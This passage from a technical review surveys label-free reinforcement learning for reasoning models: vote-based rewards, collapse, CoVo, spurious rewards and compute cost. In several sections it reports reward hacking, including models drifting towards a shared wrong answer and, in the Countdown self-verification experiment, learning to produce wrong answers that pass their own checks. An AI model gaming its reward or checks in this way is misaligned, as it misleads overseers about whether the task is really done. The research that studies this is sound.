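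The theory makes four predictions, and simulations of the model confirmed all of them:

1. The change from stability to collapse is sharp. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew by a factor of three or four.
2. The critical number falls roughly with the square of λ. Making the coupling eight times stronger reduced it from 5,750 to 60.
3. Batch size matters little. A batch 16 times larger raised the critical number only from 355 to 765.
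4. A model that starts out confident on every problem never collapses. Not one answer changed, even in runs ten times longer than usual.

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. Ordinary networks collapsed more often when there were more problems or when the starting model was less confident. A modified network, which subtracted its output for the groups in swapped order from its output for the original order to cancel any constant bias, never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding put a strong shared bias back in, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs.

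This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse. The theory was much less successful at using measurements made before training to predict which networks would collapse. Its predictions matched the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. For one network, the theory predicted that the bias would barely grow, yet 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. Some of these errors arise because training changes how strongly problems affect each other, while the theory treats this as fixed.

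Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the theory fits only some of the results from He and colleagues. It explains why large training sets can lead to collapse and why less confident models fail sooner. But in Ding's simulations, drawing 16 samples per problem instead of three nearly tripled the number of problems that could be used in training without collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sampling more reasoning paths led to earlier collapse.

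### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues used the timing of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with gold rewards. Their measure, the *Model Collapse Step*, is the training step at which reward accuracy under vote rewards falls below 1%, when nearly all paths agree on wrong answers. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later improved more on AIME 2024 after training with gold rewards. The measure predicted these gains better than pass@k, which counts how often at least one of k attempts is right. They estimate that it needed 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full gold-reward runs.

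They also say the measure needs no gold labels, but reward accuracy is agreement with the gold reward, so computing it requires gold labels. A label-free version would need a different sign of collapse, such as a vote reward close to 1.

The seven collapse steps also form two clusters, with three models between 14 and 22 and four between 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these clusters. The measure seems to fail within the Qwen3 family. He and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter model lasted longer before collapsing than the 4-billion-parameter one, but in the later comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, gold rewards raised the larger model's average score by 16.9 points and the smaller model's by 10.1.

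### Whether CoVo resists collapse

Zhang and colleagues prove a result for majority voting similar to the theorem above and argue that CoVo avoids the problem. Their evidence is that CoVo's reward accuracy stayed steady over one pass through the training data. In the best-tuned experiment by He and colleagues, plain voting also went several passes without collapsing, so one stable pass is weak evidence of what would happen later.

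Zhang and colleagues say that voting did collapse in their own run, which would make the comparison more informative. But on MATH-500 their vote-trained model finished well above the untrained one and almost level with CoVo. Either they tested it before the collapse or the collapse was mild. In both cases, the final scores don't show that CoVo held up under conditions where voting failed.

One point in CoVo's favour is that He and colleagues saw clear reward hacking within one pass when they trained with votes on Open-Reasoner-Zero, the collection that CoVo's training questions came from, although they used a different model. CoVo might also resist drifting towards answering 0. Given a state that contains the correct mass of 68.4 grams, the model should favour 68.4 over 0, so a path that then answers 0 would have low consistency. This protection works only while some path for the same prompt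 still ends in 68.4, because consistency is measured by comparing a path's answer with the other paths' answers.

CoVo could also fail to catch a shared bias that made the model favour the same answer at intermediate states as well as at the end. The comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they chose the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. A better test would train one copy of the model with CoVo and another with votes until the voting run collapses, then continue the CoVo run for several more passes.

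### What can be done about it

The simplest response is to stop training early, while accuracy is still rising. Choosing when to stop usually requires a labelled validation set. Without one, a program could track how often different problems receive the same answer. This would detect a model that increasingly answers 0 whatever the problem, but it would miss one that is becoming more confident in a different wrong answer to each problem.

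Training on a small set of test questions avoids the worst failures. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the vote reward and the gold reward both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy also improved on AIME 2024. This may explain why methods such as TTRL report few collapses. Relying on small test sets, however, limits the approach to adapting a model to a particular set of questions.

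Using new prompts throughout training doesn't seem to prevent reward hacking. He et al. trained on four collections, showing the model each question only once. The two largest collections, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, led to clear reward hacking, while those with 8,000 and 17,000 did not. The larger collections also meant more updates, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more problems from that of longer training. Ding suggests starting with problems on which the model is already confident, or training in small chunks, but has not tested either idea.

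Changing how the votes produce labels can delay the decline. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on MATH and found that the accuracy of plain majority votes fell sharply during training. Accuracy stayed stable when each question's label came from the votes on a rephrased version.

Ding tried to counter the shared bias directly by adding a bonus for varied answers across problems. In the small Transformer, a strong enough bonus stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had replaced the first shared bias with another, a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task.

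The remaining option is a check independent of the model's preferences, such as the tool-based fixes to voting described earlier. He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression, then checked it in response to a second prompt. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks, then recovered to just above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

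They class this reward as external, but it is intrinsic by the definition used here because the model being trained makes the judgment. The reward probably worked because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. For Countdown, a few lines of code could do the same check without error.

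## Why wrong self-generated labels can still improve a model

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers often works well, even though a vote for a wrong answer carries no information about the right one and training on it should entrench the mistake. Wilson and colleagues collected six results from two earlier papers, in which voting on the current model's samples produced between 55% and 100% of the improvement from gold rewards.

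They also tested whether voting can correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for problems from DeepScaleR, a set of about 29,000 math problems, and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66 (19.7%), while chance variation between samples would correct about 7%. Only three of the 134 problems closely matched a training problem, and removing them hardly changed the result, so most of the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

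### How errors cancel within a batch

Each GRPO step sums the gradients from many prompts into one update to the parameters they share. With 64 or more prompts in a batch, Wilson and colleagues found that a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own prompt. It matters mainly if the errors from many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, but the update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

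Let G_gold be the sum of the gradients in a batch under gold rewards, and G_vote the sum for the same responses under votes. Then

$$G_{\mathrm{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}} + E_\perp,$$

where E_⊥ is perpendicular to G_gold. The number β, called *shrinkage*, is the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. E_⊥ is the *misdirection*, and R is its length divided by the length of G_gold. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes where the update leads.

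Suppose each of 100 prompts has the gold gradient (1, 0), so the gold update is (100, 0). The vote is right on 60 prompts, and each of these still contributes (1, 0). On each of the other 40, the wrong label contributes (0, 2) or (0, −2), which is perpendicular to the gold direction.

- If the sideways pushes have random signs, their sum typically has length 2√40, or 12.6. The update is then about (60, 12.6), which is 12° away from the gold direction.
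- If all 40 push the same way, the update is (60, 80), which is 53° away.

Shrinkage is 0.4 in both cases. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the random errors turn the update by about 1°, but the aligned errors still turn it by 53°.

In general, the sum of B vectors v_i has the squared length

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\left[1 + (B-1)\rho\right],$$

where s² is their mean squared length and ρ, the *coherence*, measures how well pairs of vectors align on average. If ρ is 0, the length of the sum grows with the square root of B. If ρ is positive, it grows in proportion to B once B is well above 1/ρ. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, misdirection in a large batch therefore approaches

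$$R \to \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where e refers to the sideways errors and g to the gold gradients. For the aligned errors in the example, this is 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8. If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is 0 and misdirection vanishes, however often the labels are wrong.

Random label noise is the simplest case. If a program flips each gold reward r with probability ε, the expected reward is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_gold, where G_gold is the update from the unflipped rewards. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update has the same direction as the gold update and 40% of its size.

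*Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds that noise in a faulty verifier mostly slows learning, as long as right responses are more likely to earn the reward than wrong ones. But when the vote on a prompt is wrong, only wrong responses earn the reward, so this condition fails for that prompt and any benefit has to come from other prompts.

### Comparing vote and gold updates

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same samples. Even two gold updates agree imperfectly when they come from different prompts, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. They therefore split the prompts into halves and corrected for this sampling noise:

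$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other. Y is the same cosine for gold with gold, and Z for vote with vote. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

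The errors also had almost no common direction across prompts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on prompts where the model's initial majority answer was wrong, the gold gradients of two prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.0066. The average for the vote errors was 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward.

The next table compares rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The length rule flips the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones.

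| Reward | Responses scored differently from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by the length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one random response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
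| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Intuitor | – | 0.902 |
| Intuitor, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

Flipping a fifth of the rewards by a shared rule ruins the update's direction, though flipping the same share at random does not damage it. Flipping nearly a third by the rule turns the update away from gold. The rewards based on self-certainty fall short because they favour confident answers on every prompt. Intuitor's shortfall is larger on the two Llama models, where the length-adjusted cosine is 0.76 and 0.79.

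The row for one random response also applies to EMPO. When responses are rewarded for matching a randomly chosen response, each answer's expected reward is its share of the samples, which is EMPO's frequency reward. Both rewards therefore give the same expected update before any division by the standard deviation. Over a batch, the frequency reward's update seems to point slightly further from the gold-label update than the hard vote's does, because the frequency reward favours common answers even where the vote is right. On a single prompt, the frequency reward looked gentler than the hard vote.

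These comparisons include only prompts with both right and wrong responses, because gold rewards produce no gradient on the others. Vote-based rewards still produce a gradient when all the responses are wrong but disagree. When every prompt in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch was included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. Very hard prompts therefore add a lot of noise, but most of that noise has no common direction.

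### From one update to a training run

The vote and gold updates remained similar as training continued. At step 20, the vote update delivered 98% of the gold update, and their directions differed by 14°. But training on votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on gold labels raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap at step 10, so noise within each batch is probably not the main cause.

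Small errors that persist from step to step could be part of the explanation. The average cosine between vote errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. A bias shared by all problems, like the one in Ding's model of collapse, would produce this kind of persistent error, but runs of about 26 steps on a single model are too short to show whether it eventually dominates.

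Fresh labels also matter. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the step-20 responses with votes from the original model, the labels were nearly as accurate as current votes (right on 33% of prompts, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update.

Longer experiments by other groups give mixed support. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced some gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the answer a vote gives when it is wrong. Corrupting up to 30% of the labels did little harm in most settings. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse when 50% or more were corrupted. When votes replaced the gold labels entirely, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved over a long run. The deliberately corrupted labels stayed fixed during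 training, whereas a vote's errors change with the model and can grow.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less encouraging results, even for label errors that don't change during training. Training with half the labels wrong gave clearly lower accuracy than training on clean labels on all three benchmarks, and accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five modified training algorithms did no better than plain GRPO.

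Cancellation also requires enough right labels. The formula for misdirection doesn't limit shrinkage, so if nearly every vote is wrong, there may be no gold signal left to outweigh the errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on AIME 2025 and almost none of its voted labels were right. Agreement between samples rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so training also kept returning to the same errors, which gave them more chance to build up.

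### What this implies for consistency and volatility

Wilson and colleagues did not measure CoVo's reward, so we can only infer its effect on the update direction. On every prompt, CoVo gives higher rewards to answers that the model favoured early in the reasoning. The updates may therefore all push the model towards solutions that settle on an answer early, even if the answers have nothing in common. A larger batch would not remove any part of this shared direction that differs from the gold direction.

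The effect could be small. The learned reward model's errors were the most coherent in the comparison, but its cosine with gold was still 0.982. CoVo's group reward also can't score a path that commits to an answer early above one that commits to the same answer late. The curiosity term may misdirect training more, because it rewards surprising wording on every prompt.

Researchers could test this without training a model. They would score one set of responses using CoVo's reward, both with and without its curiosity term, and compare the resulting updates with those from gold labels in the same way.

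### Better formatting

Some of the gains from label-free training depend little on the direction of the update, because almost any reward would produce them. Grading programs usually look for the final answer in a particular place, such as a LaTeX box. A model trained with a reward that requires a boxed answer learns to box its answers, whether or not they are right.

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) measured this effect by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The gain was 30.6 percentage points with the standard grading program, which read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with a program that also read answers from the text, so about two-thirds of the gain came from formatting. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that the first 15 steps of training mainly taught formatting, both with gold rewards and with a reward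 for format alone. For this reason, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with worked examples, which requires no training.

Formatting may also account for some of the agreement that Wilson and colleagues found. In their gold-reward run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Both vote and gold rewards give 0 to an unreadable response, so both train the model to write readable answers. Formatting is a weaker explanation for the 13 corrected majorities, because unreadable responses aren't counted in the vote. Prabhudesai and colleagues also reported that RENT outperformed a format-only reward, which suggests that its benefit doesn't come from formatting alone.

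### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured how its accuracy on MATH-500 changed from a baseline of 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 |
| Majority votes from the original model | 27.1 |
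| Only the wrong majority votes | 24.1 |
| Random, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Voting gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards, and training only on wrong votes did nearly as well as voting. A large gain from a label-free reward on this model is therefore weak evidence that the reward identifies right answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, gold labels had a clear advantage even for Qwen.

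Training with wrong labels can improve a model partly by making it use a helpful approach more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training with the weak and uninformative rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

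A random reward has an average advantage of zero, so it is less clear how it could strengthen such a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in their revised abstract. In the usual setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% in relative terms, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A 20% rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping only removes downward pushes. Probable tokens therefore become more probable on average, even with random rewards.

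Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison alone isn't decisive, because ordinary updates under random rewards average out while a consistent bias does not, so after about 300 updates a bias 17 times smaller could match the accumulated noise. Their experiments are stronger evidence. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off, and could fall when they left it on. Shao and colleagues found the opposite over 650 steps, but they also report that runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed.

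Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong responses by chance. They calculate that if n_c of G responses are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right responses by an expected n_c(G − n_c)/G compared with gold rewards. But gold rewards would have given those responses the same total advantage, so random rewards give them zero advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 right responses out of 16 as for 14. It may help explain why training is less erratic for strong models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

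### Memorised benchmarks

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the rest of the question. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed no problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

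They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Gold-based rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily on these problems, while random rewards produced unstable training with no reliable improvement. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long, precise calculations, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with these.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports memorisation as an explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500. It reports that the model improved only marginally on LiveMathBench, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

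Newer experiments show contamination can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues used random rewards without clipping to train a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable. They acknowledge signs that this model's predecessors had also seen the benchmark. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never reasoned in code.

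*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the switch to more selective, task-focused data. Both checkpoints were trained on the same two sets of responses with the same random rewards, 16 times per set. With the first set, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With the second set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Memorised answers can't explain this difference because the problems were new, and better responses can't explain it because both checkpoints trained on the same ones. The later checkpoint seems to have had an ability that it rarely used until training happened to bring it out.

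The improvement also varied widely between runs. One run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain for that set of responses was only 4.5 points. Identifying the successful run would require labels, so random rewards are not a practical substitute for a useful signal.

Given these findings, the 13 corrected majorities could partly come from the model recalling memorised solutions or using an existing habit more often. Wilson and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model and tested it on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 family. The gradient comparisons don't depend on the benchmark. Training the same model on the same prompts with random rewards, over several seeds, would show how many majorities change when the rewards carry no information about correctness.

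## What the signals cost to compute

Training without answer labels saves the work of producing an answer key, but some label-free rewards need a lot of extra computing. Training with gold rewards also requires sampling several paths per prompt, so the extra computing comes from scoring the paths and sometimes from sampling more of them than the update uses.

### Votes and certainty scores

A program can score paths by majority vote just by extracting the final answers, counting them and comparing each one with the most common answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* timed each stage of training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards and eight paths per prompt. A training step took 37.7 seconds, including 20.1 for generating the paths, 10.9 for updating the parameters and 6.2 for computing token probabilities. The vote took 0.4 seconds, about 1% of the step. Rewarding matches with a gold answer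 should take about as long, since it requires the same kind of comparison.

Voting takes more compute when it uses paths that the update does not. TTRL trains on only 32 of the 64 paths in each vote, so with gold labels it could have generated half as many. In the timings above, generation took 53% of the step, so doubling it would make each step about 50% longer. Zuo and colleagues made ten passes through MATH500, for a total of 320,000 paths, and 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, for a total of 153,600. Each path could be up to 3,072 tokens long for most models and 32,768 for models trained to reason at length.

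Extra samples can't correct a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this error from the error of sampling too few paths.

Certainty scores also take little compute. Training already computes the probability of every token in a path, so adding up the log-probabilities takes almost no time. Entropy and self-certainty need the full distribution at each token, which means 150 million probabilities for a 1,000-token path and a vocabulary of 150,000. A program can save memory by computing each token's score and then discarding its distribution.

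Some signals from inside the model take more compute. *GRAIL* (2026) gives tokens different weights in the GRPO update, using an additional backward pass through part of the network, which made training take 49–60% longer. For Qwen3-8B, 200 steps on four H200 GPUs took 4 hours instead of 2.5.

### Counting CoVo's distances

For each prompt, CoVo computes N × T × K distances, one from each of T states on each of N paths to each of K answers. With 16 paths, 10 states and 4 answers, that is 640 distances. Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as O(NTK), meaning that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the product of the three numbers.

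This count treats every distance as equal work, although a state near the end of a path contains far more text than the bare prompt. It also doesn't show the link between N and K, since sampling more paths tends to produce more distinct answers. If all 16 paths ended in different answers, the program would need 2,560 distances.

The amount of text the model has to read depends mostly on how the program handles the *prefix*, the text that comes before the appended answer. Suppose the prompt has P tokens, the path has L tokens in T equal steps, and each answer has a tokens. If the model reads the whole prefix again for every distance, scoring one path takes

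$$K\left[TP + \frac{(T-1)L}{2} + Ta\right]$$

tokens. If it reads the path once and reuses the stored results, scoring takes

$$P + \frac{(T-1)L}{T} + TKa.$$

For a 50-token prompt, a 1,000-token path, 10 states, and 4 answers of 5 tokens each, the first formula gives 20,200 tokens and the second gives 1,150. In each total, only 200 tokens belong to the answers.

### Reading is faster than generating

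*PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes the two phases of running a language model. During *prefill*, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel, and the GPU's arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. During *decoding*, the model writes one token at a time and fetches the stored results for all earlier tokens at each step, so memory speed is the limit. Computing CoVo's distances requires only prefill, because the program supplies the answers and the model doesn't have to generate them.

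Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read 3,548 tokens per second on an A100 GPU but generated only 87. To score a path, the model read an average of 16,000 tokens, which took 4.5 seconds. Generating a 1,000-token solution would take 11.5 seconds, so scoring would take about two fifths as long. Their paths were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the average of 16,000 suggests that the model read the same prefixes many times. Reading 1,150 tokens would take 0.3 seconds, or 3% of the generation time.

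These speeds appear to be for one path at a time, but training generates many paths together. The GPU has to load the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, and one load can serve every path in the batch, so batching speeds up generation a great deal. It speeds up prefill less because prefill already processes many tokens at once.

Suppose batching makes generation 20 times faster and reading three times faster. Generating the solution then takes 0.57 seconds and reading 16,000 tokens takes 1.5 seconds, so scoring takes 2.6 times as long as generating. If scoring reads only 1,150 tokens, it takes about a fifth as long as generating. The estimate of two fifths is therefore probably too low for a training run that re-reads every prefix.

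Reading can add a lot of time in practice, as it does with a related reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* gives the model pairs of its own paths, has it write a short final answer for each pair, and adds these answers to the vote. Eight paths make 56 ordered pairs, so each path appears in 14 prompts. The reward stage took 19.2 seconds instead of 0.4, and the whole step took 57% longer, although the paper calls the added computation negligible because the model writes so little. In the CoVo example, re-reading every prefix means reading about 20 times the length of the path.

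### Reusing stored prefixes

Prefix caching avoids most of this re-reading. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, keeps the results for text it has already processed and reuses them when a new request starts with the same text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains why this doesn't change the output. Within the text, each token's stored results depend only on that token and earlier ones, so appending an answer can't affect them. The results also depend on the model's parameters, so the program has to score the paths before the next update.

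If the engine kept its results from generating the path, it would only have to process the 200 answer tokens. But vLLM, the engine that Zhang and colleagues used, stores results in blocks, usually of 16 tokens. If it reuses only complete blocks, it has to reprocess an average of 7.5 tokens for each distance. Over 40 distances, that adds 300 tokens, which is more than the 200 in the answers. Implementers of CoVo may also want to check that the engine still uses its cache when computing the probabilities of supplied tokens.

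The time saved can also be much smaller than you would expect from the token counts. *RKSC* (2026) tested prefix sharing on Qwen2.5-7B in batches of eight. It found no benefit for prefixes of 128 or 256 tokens, but speed-ups of 1.13 times at 512 tokens and 1.45 times at 1,024. Fixed overhead, such as allocating memory, cancelled out the time saved on short prefixes. Half the states in the 1,000-token example have prefixes shorter than 500 tokens.

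### Reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens

Re-reading every prefix is impractical for long solutions if the number of states grows with the length. A 30,000-token path with a new state every 100 tokens has 300 states. For four candidate answers, re-reading every prefix takes about 18 million tokens, or 85 minutes at Zhang and colleagues' reading speed. Generating the path at 87 tokens per second would take less than six minutes. Reading the path once and reusing the prefix takes about 36,000 tokens, or 10 seconds.

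Using only ten states would reduce the re-reading to about 540,000 tokens, or two and a half minutes. But each step would then contain 3,000 tokens, and the model's top answer could change several times within a step without affecting consistency or volatility.

These times are probably too low, because each token takes longer to process as the text before it grows. Stored prefixes also take up memory, about 57 kilobytes per token for Qwen2.5-7B at the usual precision, so 16 paths of 30,000 tokens need about 28 gigabytes. An engine that runs out of space discards the least recently used blocks, so the program should score each path soon after generating it.

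### Resampling, judges and external checks

Rewards based on resampling take more compute because the model has to generate new text. Sampling k continuations from each of m evenly spaced points on a path generates km/2 times the path's length in new text, if the new endings are about as long as the old ones. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five cuts per path and four continuations from each cut. By the formula, the continuations total ten times the length of the original path, or 91% of all generated tokens, which matches the measured share.

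Their reward credits each part of a path for how much it raises the share of continuations that reach the gold answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems, training with this reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens allowed only 50 updates with this reward, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and it finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. Sampling only one continuation per cut reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal time.

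The gap was smaller at equal time because the GPU generated the continuations in large batches and did not train on them. Their figures imply about 30,000 tokens per second, compared with the 87 that Zhang and colleagues measured. The model was about a fifth of the size and the GPU was newer, but batching probably explains most of the difference.

CoVo hasn't had a comparable test. Zhang and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of voting but don't report the training time of each method. In the independent comparison described earlier, CoVo was about four points less accurate than TTRL despite its extra scoring.

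This table compares the extra computation for the same 1,000-token path at the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured. The resampling rows apply when the engine has stored the prefix. The judge is a model of the same size that writes a 300-token assessment.

| Scoring method | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Time, as a share of generating the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote or certainty score | 0 | 0 | about 0% |
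| CoVo, reusing the prefix | 1,150 | 0 | 3% |
| CoVo, re-reading every prefix | 20,200 | 0 | 49% |
| One new ending after 75% of the path | 0 | 250 | 25% |
| Four new endings after 80% of the path | 0 | 800 | 80% |
| Four continuations from each of five cuts | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000% |
| Judge with a written assessment | 1,050 | 300 | 33% |

Prefix caching does little to speed up a judge that writes out its reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) found that caching cut the wait for the judge's first token from 94 to 36 milliseconds but barely changed the total time, because the judge spent most of that time generating its assessment.

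A separately trained reward model doesn't have to generate text, but it takes up memory and has to be prepared before use. *Range-GRPO* (2026) used a judge that shared four GPUs with the policy, and training took 16.3 hours. A competing method with a trained reward model took 19.0 hours, including 2.6 hours to prepare that model, and used a fifth GPU during its main training phase.

The extra model may not make training more stable, either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* used three process reward models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two with seven billion, to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All three runs collapsed within 30–40 steps.

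External checkers need little or no GPU time. A CPU can test a short program or check a formal proof while the GPU generates other paths. A slow test can still delay training if the update has to wait for every result.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The easiest way to reduce CoVo's computation is to count the answers first and skip prompts on which all paths agree. On the remaining prompts, the program could drop the rarest rival answers. In the earlier example, 16 paths gave five answers, two of which appeared only once. If the program compared each path's own answer with only the three most common ones, it would compute 40% fewer distances for 14 of the paths. However, dropping rivals could inflate the consistency of some paths.

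CoVo also averages its scores within each answer group, so it could compute distances for only some of the paths. With a limit of three paths per group, it would score 11 of those 16 paths, but the average would be noisier.

*OptPO* (2025) saves samples by ending a vote once the consensus looks reliable. Even stopping only when the result is certain would save some, because if the first 33 of 64 planned paths agree, the other 31 can't change the winner. Checking after every path would lose the benefits of batching, so a practical version might generate eight paths at a time.

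ETTRL, which He and colleagues describe as a more efficient form of TTRL, uses a tree search in which paths can branch from a shared beginning. This could reduce CoVo's computation too, because the program would compute the distances for each shared state only once. But paths with the same beginning also share any mistake in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

Another way to reduce compute is to train on fewer questions. *SelectTTRL* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to select a subset, then runs unmodified TTRL on it. Training on a quarter of the questions for the same number of passes would cut the compute for sampling and updating by about three quarters, not counting the compute used for selection.

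Singh and colleagues tested a similar idea with gold rewards. For each training step, they drew 24 candidate prompts and used the model's internal activations to predict its chance of solving each one, which required processing the prompts but generating no text. They trained on the six prompts whose predicted chances were closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random. At equal training time, this improved accuracy by 1.0 point for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO, which adds no computation, came within half a point of the selection method.
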